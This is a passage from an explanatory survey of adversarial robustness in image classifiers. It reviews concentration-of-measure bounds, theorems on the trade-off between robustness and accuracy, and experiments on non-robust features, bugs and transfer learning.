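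With a more general theorem, researchers can do this kind of check by measurement, on any data. The theorem concerns every region that contains at least a share α of the data, expanded to include everything within the perturbation budget ε. No classifier with an error rate of α or more can have an error rate under attack below the smallest share of data in any of these expanded regions. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched image collections for regions that grow as little as possible. They covered the dense clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. On CIFAR-10, with the standard budget of 8 colour levels, they found a region with 5.9% of the images that grew to 18.1% when expanded. Another region grew from 14.2% to 29.2%. They compared it with the network of Mądry and colleagues, which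 had 12.7% clean error and about 53% error under attack, and concluded that concentration was not the only reason for the network's vulnerability.

Because this search could easily miss better regions, the true limit might have been even lower. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) instead searched among regions with one flat boundary. They tested the method on artificial bell-curve data, for which the exact answer is 84.13%, and got 84.18%. On CIFAR-10, their best region barely grew.

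| CIFAR-10, budget of 8 levels | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Region found by Mahloujifar and colleagues | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| Region found by Prescott and colleagues | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| Top RobustBench entry, April 2026 | 6.3% | 26.3% |

At an error rate of about 5%, concentration therefore forces at most about one extra percentage point of error under attack, while the best model on the leaderboard loses 20 points. Concentration in this sense explains very little of the vulnerability seen on CIFAR-10.

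These figures assume an imaginary classifier that is wrong only in one region, which the search chose without looking at labels. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, showed that for two overlapping bell-curve classes, the best such region lies far from the border between them, so the classifier would fail on the easiest inputs and get all the hard ones right. Real models are more likely to fail on images that people also find ambiguous. When Zhang and Evans restricted the search to regions about as ambiguous as real models' errors, the limit on robust accuracy for a classifier with at least 8% clean error fell from about 90% to 82%. The best model they compared had 66%, so ambiguous images account for part of the gap between that model and the original limit, but less than half.

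### Other geometric explanations

Some theorems establish vulnerability even for classifiers that make no errors on clean data. Shafahi and colleagues proved one for classes spread thinly enough over the space of possible images, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends related reasoning to networks with random weights. If theorems like Shafahi's applied to photographs, even perfect accuracy would not make a classifier robust.

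Whether these theorems apply depends on how much of the input space each class takes up. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if most of at least one class fits into a volume that shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. People recognise objects despite small changes to a picture, which suggests that photographs meet this condition. If every class is concentrated in this way and the classes are well separated, a robust classifier does exist, though the proof gives no general way to train one.

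In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) estimated the volume occupied by image classes of seeds, dishes and AI-generated pictures, and found that it shrank at least exponentially as resolution rose. With those volumes, the minimum chance of vulnerability given by Shafahi's theorem is below zero, so we learn nothing from it about these images. The real classes may be more varied than the images used for the estimates, since the team produced at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering a much smaller number of originals.

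Attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolution. Between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels, the average squared change per colour value needed to fool the most robust model 90% of the time fell by a factor of about 6 for the dishes and over 20 for the AI-generated pictures. The formula for a flat boundary and fixed noise predicts that the total length of the change stays constant, which would have meant a fall of about 39-fold. The team left open whether the data or the networks made attacks easier.

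A rival explanation attributes vulnerability to how networks label images that never appear in a test set. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, for example, a cat with over 90% confidence. By one measure of dimension, the images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently classifies as cats vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real cat pictures vary in about 10. The network's cat region thus fills almost all of image space, and every picture of a dog or an airplane lies close to it. Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy. This correlation doesn't show which causes which, but the explanation fits the fact that a network can have 95% clean accuracy on real images and no robustness,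 which the sphere theorem doesn't explain. Clean accuracy only measures performance on real pictures, so it gives almost no information about how the network labels the rest of the space.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, also says the sphere bound alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

### How small the error rate has to become

The sphere theorem sets a ceiling. On data like the spheres, a classifier that makes many errors cannot be robust, but one that makes few errors can still have them in bad places. Work on accuracy raises the ceiling, which gives some support to the progress version of the same-problem claim, but the ceiling rises very slowly. Ford's formula has the same shape, and with a σ of 0.1 it gives these distances:

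| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

Doubling the distance from 0.23 requires an error rate of about 1.6 in a million, some 6,000 times lower than 1%. To keep the nearest error outside the standard CIFAR-10 ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a network could mislabel at most about 3 in 10 million noisy copies of a picture. Networks in 2019 had far higher error rates. When Ford and colleagues trained one on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures with a σ of 0.15, it correctly labeled 99.9% of the noisy training pictures but only 77.5% of the noisy test pictures.

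If a network's error rate falls with the square root of the computation spent on it, as in the earlier illustration of scaling, reducing the error rate 6,000-fold takes about 37 million times as much computation. On MNIST, adversarial training increased the distance nearly fourfold without reducing clean error. Even if the geometry of the theorems held for photographs, making classifiers robust by improving ordinary accuracy would take a very large amount of computation.

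## Theorems in which robustness costs accuracy, and the replies to them

On the two spheres, a classifier that makes no errors is also perfectly robust. With other kinds of data, no classifier can be robust without giving up some of the accuracy that would otherwise be possible. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a simple artificial task, and researchers have since argued about whether photographs resemble it.

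### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each input in the task has d + 1 features and a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

If p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the first feature alone gives 95% accuracy, while the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all the weak features also has mean ηy, but its standard deviation is only 1/√d, or 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so its sign is wrong only 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses this average and ignores the first feature is 99.87% accurate. This accuracy is the same for any d if η = 3/√d.

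Suppose an adversary may change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 here. Subtracting 2ηy from each weak feature moves its mean from ηy to −ηy. The average then has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time, although each feature has moved by much less than its random variation. The first feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature keeps its 95% accuracy under attack.

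A cleverer combination of features cannot avoid the conflict. Take any classifier, and let a be its error rate on unaltered inputs whose first feature matches the label, and b its error rate on those whose first feature does not. Its clean error is

δ = pa + (1 − p)b

After the attack, the weak features have exactly the distribution they would have if the label were −y. This leaves two cases:

- With probability p, the first feature matches the true label y. The altered input then looks just like an unaltered input with label −y and a wrong first feature. The classifier gets such inputs wrong, and so outputs y, with probability b.
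- With probability 1 − p, the first feature is −y. The altered input looks just like an unaltered input with label −y and a correct first feature, so the classifier outputs y with probability a.

Its accuracy under this attack is therefore pb + (1 − p)a. The first term equals p/(1 − p) times (1 − p)b. Because p is at least one half, the second term is at most pa, and so at most p/(1 − p) times pa. Adding the two gives the theorem:

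robust accuracy ≤ δp / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19.

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The classifier that uses only the first feature achieves the figures in the last row. No classifier can have robust accuracy above 95%, since robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy.

More data would not help, because even someone who knew the exact distribution would face the same limits. Tsipras and colleagues also calculated the results of training a simple linear classifier with unlimited data, when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975. Ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p for both.

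The theorem refutes the no-conflict version of the same-problem claim as a general rule. It also counts against the progress version for data of this kind, where raising clean accuracy above 95% requires giving up robustness. The theorem does not establish whether photographs are data of this kind, which the team investigated with training experiments.

### Errors near the decision boundary

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

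robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is another name for clean error. Boundary error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets right but that are within ε of its decision boundary, where its answer changes. A classifier with 95% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy has a natural error of 5% and a boundary error of 35%, which add up to a robust error of 40%.

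The formula holds for every classifier and does not imply a conflict, since both parts could be zero. To show that the two parts can conflict, Zhang and colleagues built an example in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. The correct label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width ε, so a different label is always within the adversary's reach.

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
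|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stripes | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The classifier with the lowest robust error in this example ignores its input completely.

Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error. The first penalises wrong answers on unaltered inputs. The second penalises any difference between the model's output on an input and its output on the worst altered copy, whether or not either is correct. A weight balances the two terms, and changing it in the striped example moves the solution from the first classifier to the second. Zhang and colleagues proved that the bound behind the method is the tightest that holds for all data and all classifiers. They also used the method to win a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. But its usefulness in practice doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable, because the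 trade-off could equally well come from a limitation of current training.

### Measuring the distance between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the trade-off is a limitation of this kind. They call data r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between pictures from different classes in four image datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into broader ones such as dog and bird.

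| Dataset | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

The team excluded a few very noisy pictures and duplicates from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 0.212 means that any two training pictures from different classes differ by at least 54 levels in some colour value. The training set is therefore r-separated with r equal to half that distance, 0.106 or 27 levels, while the usual perturbation budget is 8 levels.

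If the data are r-separated, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and also perfectly robust to any change smaller than r. It measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class, and picks the class with the smallest distance. The proof takes three steps:

1. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class.
2. A change smaller than r can alter each of these distances by less than r, because of the triangle inequality.
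3. The altered input is therefore less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still gives the right answer.

This does not contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because their data are not r-separated for any r above zero. The weak features follow bell curves with unlimited tails, so their values overlap between the two classes, and the first feature is sometimes wrong. Yang and colleagues also pointed out that the theorem needs a budget of 2η, the full gap between the two classes' averages on each weak feature. Since usual budgets are much smaller than the distances they measured between classes, they concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

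### Why a separated sample proves little

The proof requires every possible member of each class to be separated from those of the other classes, but the measurements cover only the pictures in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this and argued that any closer pairs from different classes must be too rare to appear in the test sets. However, a finite sample with many features is easy to separate, even when the classes overlap.

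Their measurement would be misleading on the artificial task above. Suppose someone draws 50,000 points from it, with 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. The ℓ∞ distance between two points is the largest of 10,000 random differences, so every pair of points from different classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, over 60 times the budget of 0.06. The sample would pass the separation test by a far wider margin than CIFAR-10 does. Yet the theorem rules out any classifier with both 99% clean accuracy and more than 19% robust accuracy on new points from the same source.

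This also weakens the comparison with the budget of 2η. In the artificial task, the class averages differ by 0.06 on each weak feature, while individual points are more than 4 apart. We therefore can't infer the gap between class averages from the distance between individual photographs.

A classifier could get perfect scores on any fixed set of separated pictures by memorising them all, including the test pictures. The classifier in the proof needs similar knowledge, because it uses the distance to every possible member of each class, which nobody can calculate from the training pictures alone.

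Human vision, which copes well with small changes to the pixels, is better evidence that an accurate and robust classifier is possible. But Tsipras and colleagues noted that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle patterns that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that good accuracy and robustness can go together, but not that a robust classifier can reach the highest benchmark scores.

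Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, training may not find it. On CIFAR-10, one of the networks that Yang and colleagues trained with TRADES resisted a ten-step PGD attack on about 91% of the training pictures but only 49% of the test pictures, so it had learned to be robust mainly around pictures it had already seen. They also cited an example, constructed by other researchers, in which finding a robust and accurate classifier takes much more computation than finding one that is merely accurate. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) focuses on how limited data can cause a trade-off that unlimited data would remove.

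### Whether the right answer should stay the same

Robust accuracy counts the original label as correct for every change to the input within the budget. This is wrong in the striped example, where the true label differs from one stripe to the next.

The artificial task with weak features is harder to judge. Suppose the first feature is +1 and an attack has moved the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03. Someone who knew the exact distribution but not about the attack would be more than 99.999% sure that the label was −1. Under robust accuracy, that answer is an error. Treating it as an error makes sense if the weak features represent faint pixel patterns that people ignore when they label a picture, but if the features are part of what defines the class, a good classifier ought to change its answer.

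Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that a small change can make the original label wrong on real images too. In an ordinary adversarial example, the model changes its answer when it should not. They studied the opposite failure, in which the correct label changes but the model keeps its old answer. For example, they turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and overly robust models still classified it as a 3.

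A single budget cannot prevent both failures if the distance measure does not match what people see. In one ImageNet picture, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size left the bird easy to recognise. A model that ignores every change of this size will miss the pineapple, while a model with a smaller budget may still misclassify the picture after changes that leave the bird recognisable.

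The team tested this on MNIST by altering digits within an ℓ∞ budget and asking 40 people to label them. They counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. With a budget of 0.4, a program succeeded on 37% of the digits it altered, and one of the researchers, working by hand, succeeded on 88%. They then tested a network with a mathematical proof of at least 87% robust accuracy at this budget. It agreed with the labellers on 63% of the program's digits and only 12% of the researcher's. This doesn't contradict the proof, which measured accuracy against the original labels.

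With a budget of 0.3, the program changed what people saw in 21 of 100 cases. An ordinary network's output matched the new human labels in 33% of these cases, and that of a network adversarially trained with the same budget matched in none, although both networks were 99% accurate on unaltered digits. A model can therefore have high clean and robust accuracy and still have become less reliable on images whose correct label has changed.

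These budgets are about ten times the usual one for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25 levels can reliably fool human labellers on that dataset, but report no such failures at the usual 8. Mislabelled pictures of this kind therefore probably explain little of the accuracy lost on the standard leaderboards, though they could matter more if researchers adopt larger budgets.

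Tramèr and colleagues also proved a result that resembles the limit version of the same-problem claim. Suppose a distance measure always places a picture closer to every picture with the same label than to any picture with a different label. Anyone with this measure could classify every picture perfectly by choosing the nearest of one labelled example per class. Constructing the measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification task. But a threat model doesn't need such a strong measure. Such a measure must place a photograph of a cat closer to every cartoon cat than to any photograph of a dog, whereas a sensible budget only requires the label to stay the same within a small region around each picture.

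### A fault in the training objective

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, make a narrower objection. They accept that the best label should stay the same within a small perturbation budget, but not that its probability should. Suppose 90% of people would call a picture a cat, but only 70% would call a slightly altered copy one. A perfect model of human judgement would output 90% for the first and 70% for the second. Adversarial training would penalise the 70%, because the usual objective compares the output on the altered copy with the probability for the original. Even with unlimited data, training therefore pushes the model away from the true probabilities.

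Their alternative compares the model's output at each altered point with the true probability at that same point:

Usual objective: worst gap between the truth at x and the model's output at x′

Alternative: worst gap between the truth at x′ and the model's output at x′

Here x′ is any point within the budget around x. The true probabilities minimise the alternative objective, so the conflict disappears in theory, but nobody knows the true probability at x′. Pang and colleagues proved that, for suitable measures of the gap, the two objectives differ by no more than a constant that depends only on the data. They therefore kept the usual comparison but replaced the standard loss with a squared error.

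When Pang and colleagues made this change to TRADES with a small network on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 83.5%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at about 49%. With ordinary adversarial training, the change lowered clean accuracy slightly, from 82.5% to 82.1%, and raised robust accuracy by one point. Both networks remained far below the clean accuracy of about 95% that non-adversarial training can achieve, so correcting the objective recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a trade-off remains when data are limited. Their objection also doesn't affect leaderboard scores, which depend only on the most probable label.

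### A lasting cost in linear transformers

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) extends the trade-off to transformers, the type of network behind language models. A transformer can learn a new task from labelled examples in its input, without changing its parameters. The theorem covers a simplified transformer with linear attention. Each task is to tell apart two bell-shaped classes with opposite means and the same pattern of variances, turned in a random direction. The theorem assumes that the attack is smaller than the distance from the origin to a class mean, and that the network has enough layers for the data.

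With unlimited training tasks and examples, an adversarially trained network of this kind reaches the highest robust accuracy any classifier could. But its clean accuracy remains below the best possible by a fixed amount, unless the data have the same variance in every direction that helps separate the classes.

The reason is that the two goals require different weights. If a feature has mean μ and variance λ, and the features vary independently, the best weights are

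For clean accuracy: μ / λ

For robust accuracy: μ / (λ + τ)

where τ grows with the budget. A feature with a small mean and a very small variance is useful on ordinary data, because it is so consistent. It is also easy to attack, because a small change can cancel its mean.

Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01. The best classifier for clean accuracy gives the second feature 20 times the weight of the first. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, τ is about 0.19, and the best robust classifier gives the second feature only about 1.2 times the weight.

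| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best for clean accuracy | 98.7% | 50% |
| Best for robust accuracy | 89% | 80% |

No classifier, however flexible, can exceed the 98.7% or the 80% on such data.

Kumano also proved the converse, that ordinary training never reaches the best robust accuracy on these data, however many tasks and examples the network sees. This counts against the progress version in both directions, but only for bell-shaped classes. In an experiment with six-layer transformers that used ordinary attention, on pairs of classes from the photograph collection Caltech-256, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6% and raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4%.

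### How far the decision boundary moves

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved a limit on how much adversarial training can distort a classifier. They compared the region that the most accurate classifier assigns to one class with the region that the most robust one assigns to it, and measured the mismatch as the greatest distance from any point in either region to the other region. For a budget of ε, this distance is at most a constant times √ε if the boundary of the most accurate classifier has corners, and a constant times ε if it is smooth.

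An earlier bound by two of the same researchers was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so for an ε of 0.03 that factor is about 0.999, which made the bound useless. The factors in the new bounds are 0.17 and 0.03, but the constants also depend on the data and usually grow with the number of dimensions.

The result is consistent with the theorems in which robustness reduces accuracy, because it describes what happens when the budget shrinks and the data stay the same. Tsipras and his co-authors used a budget large enough to reverse all the weak features, and Zhang's team made the stripes exactly as wide as the budget. The result also bounds how far the boundary moves, and a small movement can cause many errors if much of the data lies near it.

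Morris and colleagues suggest that earlier conflicts between robustness and accuracy arose because the classifiers were too simple. They cite Nakkiran's theorem about a task where any linear classifier with low clean error must have high robust error. They describe the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as another result about linear classifiers, but its proof covers every classifier, so a more complex classifier would not avoid that conflict.

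Their own theorem allows any form of classifier but requires some data in every part of the input space. Photographs probably don't meet that requirement, since they occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. A version for finite samples requires the number of training examples to grow at least as fast as ε^(−1.5d). If the data filled all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image and ε were 0.03, that number would have about 7,000 digits.

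## Experiments that train for robustness and measure accuracy

The theorems do not show how much robustness lowers accuracy on real photographs. Researchers can measure the drop for a particular method by training the same network design twice on the same pictures, once normally and once adversarially.

### The cost of adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. Ordinary training gave 95.2% accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training, with the standard limit of 8 levels of change per pixel, lowered that by 7.9 percentage points to 87.3%, but the network kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, from 99.2% to 98.8%, even though the limit was 30% of each pixel's range. The adversarially trained digit network still got 89.3% right under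 the strongest attack they tried.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, a common network design. They attacked both versions of the network under several limits on how much the attack could change each image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Budget of 3 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
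| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial (8 levels) | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |

Their attack aims at one particular wrong label, which is usually easier to withstand, so the 61.6% is not comparable with the 45.8% above.

These experiments change only the training method, so the method must account for both the gain in robustness and the loss of accuracy. They are counterexamples to the version of the same-problem claim that says reliability and capability never conflict. They cannot show that the loss is necessary, because another method might reach the same robustness with a smaller loss. Later methods have done so. The top RobustBench entry in April 2026 had much higher clean and robust accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' network.

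A network can also be too small to learn robust classification. When Mądry's team trained their smallest networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every picture, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

### A benefit when data are scarce

Tsipras and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of different sizes. With few pictures, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, more clearly on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. The benefit shrank as they added pictures and eventually became a loss. On the full datasets, clean accuracy fell further as the allowed perturbation grew, and mixing unaltered pictures into the training batches did not prevent this.

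They explain the benefit as a form of data augmentation, the common practice of adding flipped or cropped copies of training pictures so that a network learns to ignore changes that don't matter. A small training set may not contain enough information to teach a network that tiny pixel changes don't affect which digit a picture shows, and adversarial training supplies that information. With a large training set, the network can learn which faint patterns predict the label, but adversarial training stops it from using them.

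A simpler experiment on MNIST supports the second half of this explanation. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers using only the input features that correlate fairly strongly with the label, and these classifiers were robust without adversarial training. Adding features with weaker correlations raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, much as in the team's theorem about an artificial task.

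### Learning from labels that look wrong

Photographs also contain faint but predictive patterns, as Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed with an unusual experiment. They call a pattern a non-robust feature if it predicts the label on ordinary data but a small perturbation can reverse it. The experiment has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on ordinary pictures.
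2. Assign each training picture a new class. In one version the new class is random. In the other it depends on the old class, so that, for example, every dog becomes a frog.
3. Alter each picture slightly until the network outputs the new class. To a person, the dog still looks like a dog.
4. Label the altered picture with the new class, and train a second network from scratch on these pictures alone.
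5. Test the second network on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10% accuracy, they got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones.

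The version with fixed labels gives stronger evidence, despite its lower accuracy. Every training picture labelled "frog" shows a dog. If the second network had learned only from what people can see, it would call real dogs frogs and get almost every test picture wrong. Only the perturbations connect the training pictures labelled "frog" with real frogs, so they must contain patterns that also occur in unaltered pictures of frogs.

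Ordinary training teaches a network to use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people can't see. Adversarial training penalises the use of patterns that an attack can reverse. If those patterns also help predict the label, a robust network has less information to use, which would explain its lower clean accuracy. If different networks learn similar patterns of this kind, that would also explain why pictures altered to fool one network often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues found that, of five network designs, those that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also the most easily fooled by attacks made for the original network. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, was 86.0% accurate on pictures altered to fool an ordinarily trained network of the same design, barely below its clean accuracy.

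However, the experiment measures how well a network can do with non-robust features alone, not how much they add for a network that already uses robust ones. If the two carry much the same information, giving one up would reduce accuracy only slightly. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that a loss of accuracy is unavoidable. They describe artificial data on which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training produces one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

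### Leaks, copies and bugs

The online journal Distill published several responses to the experiment in 2019, and the original team answered them in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the attack also leaks traces of robust features into the pictures. Suppose a robust feature has the value +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. If the new labels are random, the feature averages 0.1 among pictures labelled "cat" and −0.1 among those labelled "dog", and a network can learn from that difference. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features of the relabelled pictures. With random labels, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the real test set, so some of the accuracy in that version comes from robust features. With fixed labels, it reached only 6.8%, which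 is worse than guessing. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the version with fixed labels for this reason. In that version, the pictures labelled "cat" are dogs with a value of about −0.9, so a network that relied on this feature would get real cats wrong.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without altering any pictures. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, used it to label the training set, and kept only the 18,768 pictures it got wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures and their wrong labels reached 49.7% on the real test set. He also had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing, and a second network trained on those labeled pictures classified 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, so the second network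 is partly a copy of the first. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this but argued that the second network copies features. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, and a second network can learn the same association, which often holds in real pictures. Wallace's experiment therefore shows that useful information can pass through wrong labels in more than one way, but it does not show that the perturbations lack useful information.

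Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, raised the objection that matters most for the same-problem claim. He altered pictures to make one network misclassify them while ten others still classified them correctly. These attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on their target but only 0.8% of the time on a newly trained network, where PGD attacks succeeded 52.1% of the time. When he used them in the relabelling experiment with fixed labels, the second network scored only 2.5% on the real test set, so these perturbations contained almost nothing useful. They exploited faults in a single network, which he called bugs.

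Nakkiran also found that the original effect was weaker with a different attack. When the training set was made using an ordinary PGD attack with a budget of 8 levels, the second network gave the correct label for 23.7% of real test pictures, but for 40.4% it gave the label assigned to the visible object in the relabelled training set. The network had learned more from the visible objects than from the perturbations.

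Whether attacks exploit features or bugs matters because removing a bug need not reduce accuracy. Nakkiran's clearest example is a set of nearly all-black and all-white images, a tenth of them mislabelled. When a network was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never denied that bugs exist. They had claimed that networks would still be vulnerable through non-robust features even if every bug were fixed.

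*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimates how common bugs are. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether an altered picture also changed the copies' average output. Under the loosest of their thresholds, an attack exploits a bug if that output moves less than a tenth as far as it does between typical pictures of the two classes. By this standard, bugs explained 64% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of one level, but only 0.2% with the standard budget of eight. A fault common to all the copies would count as a feature, so the true share of bugs may be higher.

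They also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for parameters where small changes barely affect the loss. It removed many of the bugs and raised accuracy under one-level attacks from 66.5% to 79.1%, but accuracy under eight-level attacks was still below 1%. Earlier researchers had found that the method improves robustness without lowering clean accuracy. Fixing bugs therefore seems to make a model slightly more robust without making it less accurate, but only against the weakest attacks.

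Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful non-robust features are outside classification. They built two versions of Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset based on ImageNet, one with only robust features and one with only non-robust features. They then trained networks on each version, both with labels and with methods that need no labels, such as restoring noisy images. The table gives each method's accuracy as a share of its accuracy with natural images.

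| Features in the training pictures | Training with labels | Training to restore noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 88% | 86% |
| Non-robust | 65% | 14% |

Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of training, learning from labels. The explanation for the loss of accuracy still holds, because the classifiers that show it are trained that way. But the conclusion suggests that a network that gives up these features could lose accuracy on its own test set and still learn more that is useful for other tasks.

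### Robust models as a starting point for other tasks

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) studied transfer learning, where developers train a network on one large dataset and then adapt it to another task. They trained ImageNet classifiers with and without adversarial training, then adapted them to twelve other image datasets, including aircraft, flowers and food. In one set of tests they trained only a new final layer, and in the other they continued training the whole network.

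| New task | Final layer only: robust start | Ordinary start | Whole network: robust start | Ordinary start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 81.3% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2% | 60.1% | 89.2% | 86.2% |
| Aircraft | 44.2% | 38.5% | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| Flowers | 92.1% | 91.8% | 96.9% | 97.1% |
| Average of all twelve | 73.6% | 68.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

The robust models transferred better on average, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet. Strong adversarial training lowered one network design's ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8%, but after further training the robust version reached 97.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.1% for the ordinary version. Among equally robust models, though, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better. Salman and colleagues therefore think that robustness and accuracy each help transfer separately, while adversarial training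 raises robustness at the expense of accuracy.

Much of the average gain comes from the two CIFAR collections. Without them, the gain falls from about 5 points to under 3 when only the final layer is trained, and to about half a point when the whole network is. The best budget for most of the other collections was about ten times smaller than for these two, so the adversarial training that helped was mild in most cases.

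The starting models were robust, but the table shows only accuracy on unaltered pictures. The adapted models may have lost their robustness, because adaptation is ordinary training, which rewards non-robust features again. The results show that robustness training can make a model more useful on other tasks, which supports the progress version in the direction from reliability to capability.

### Altered pictures as extra training data

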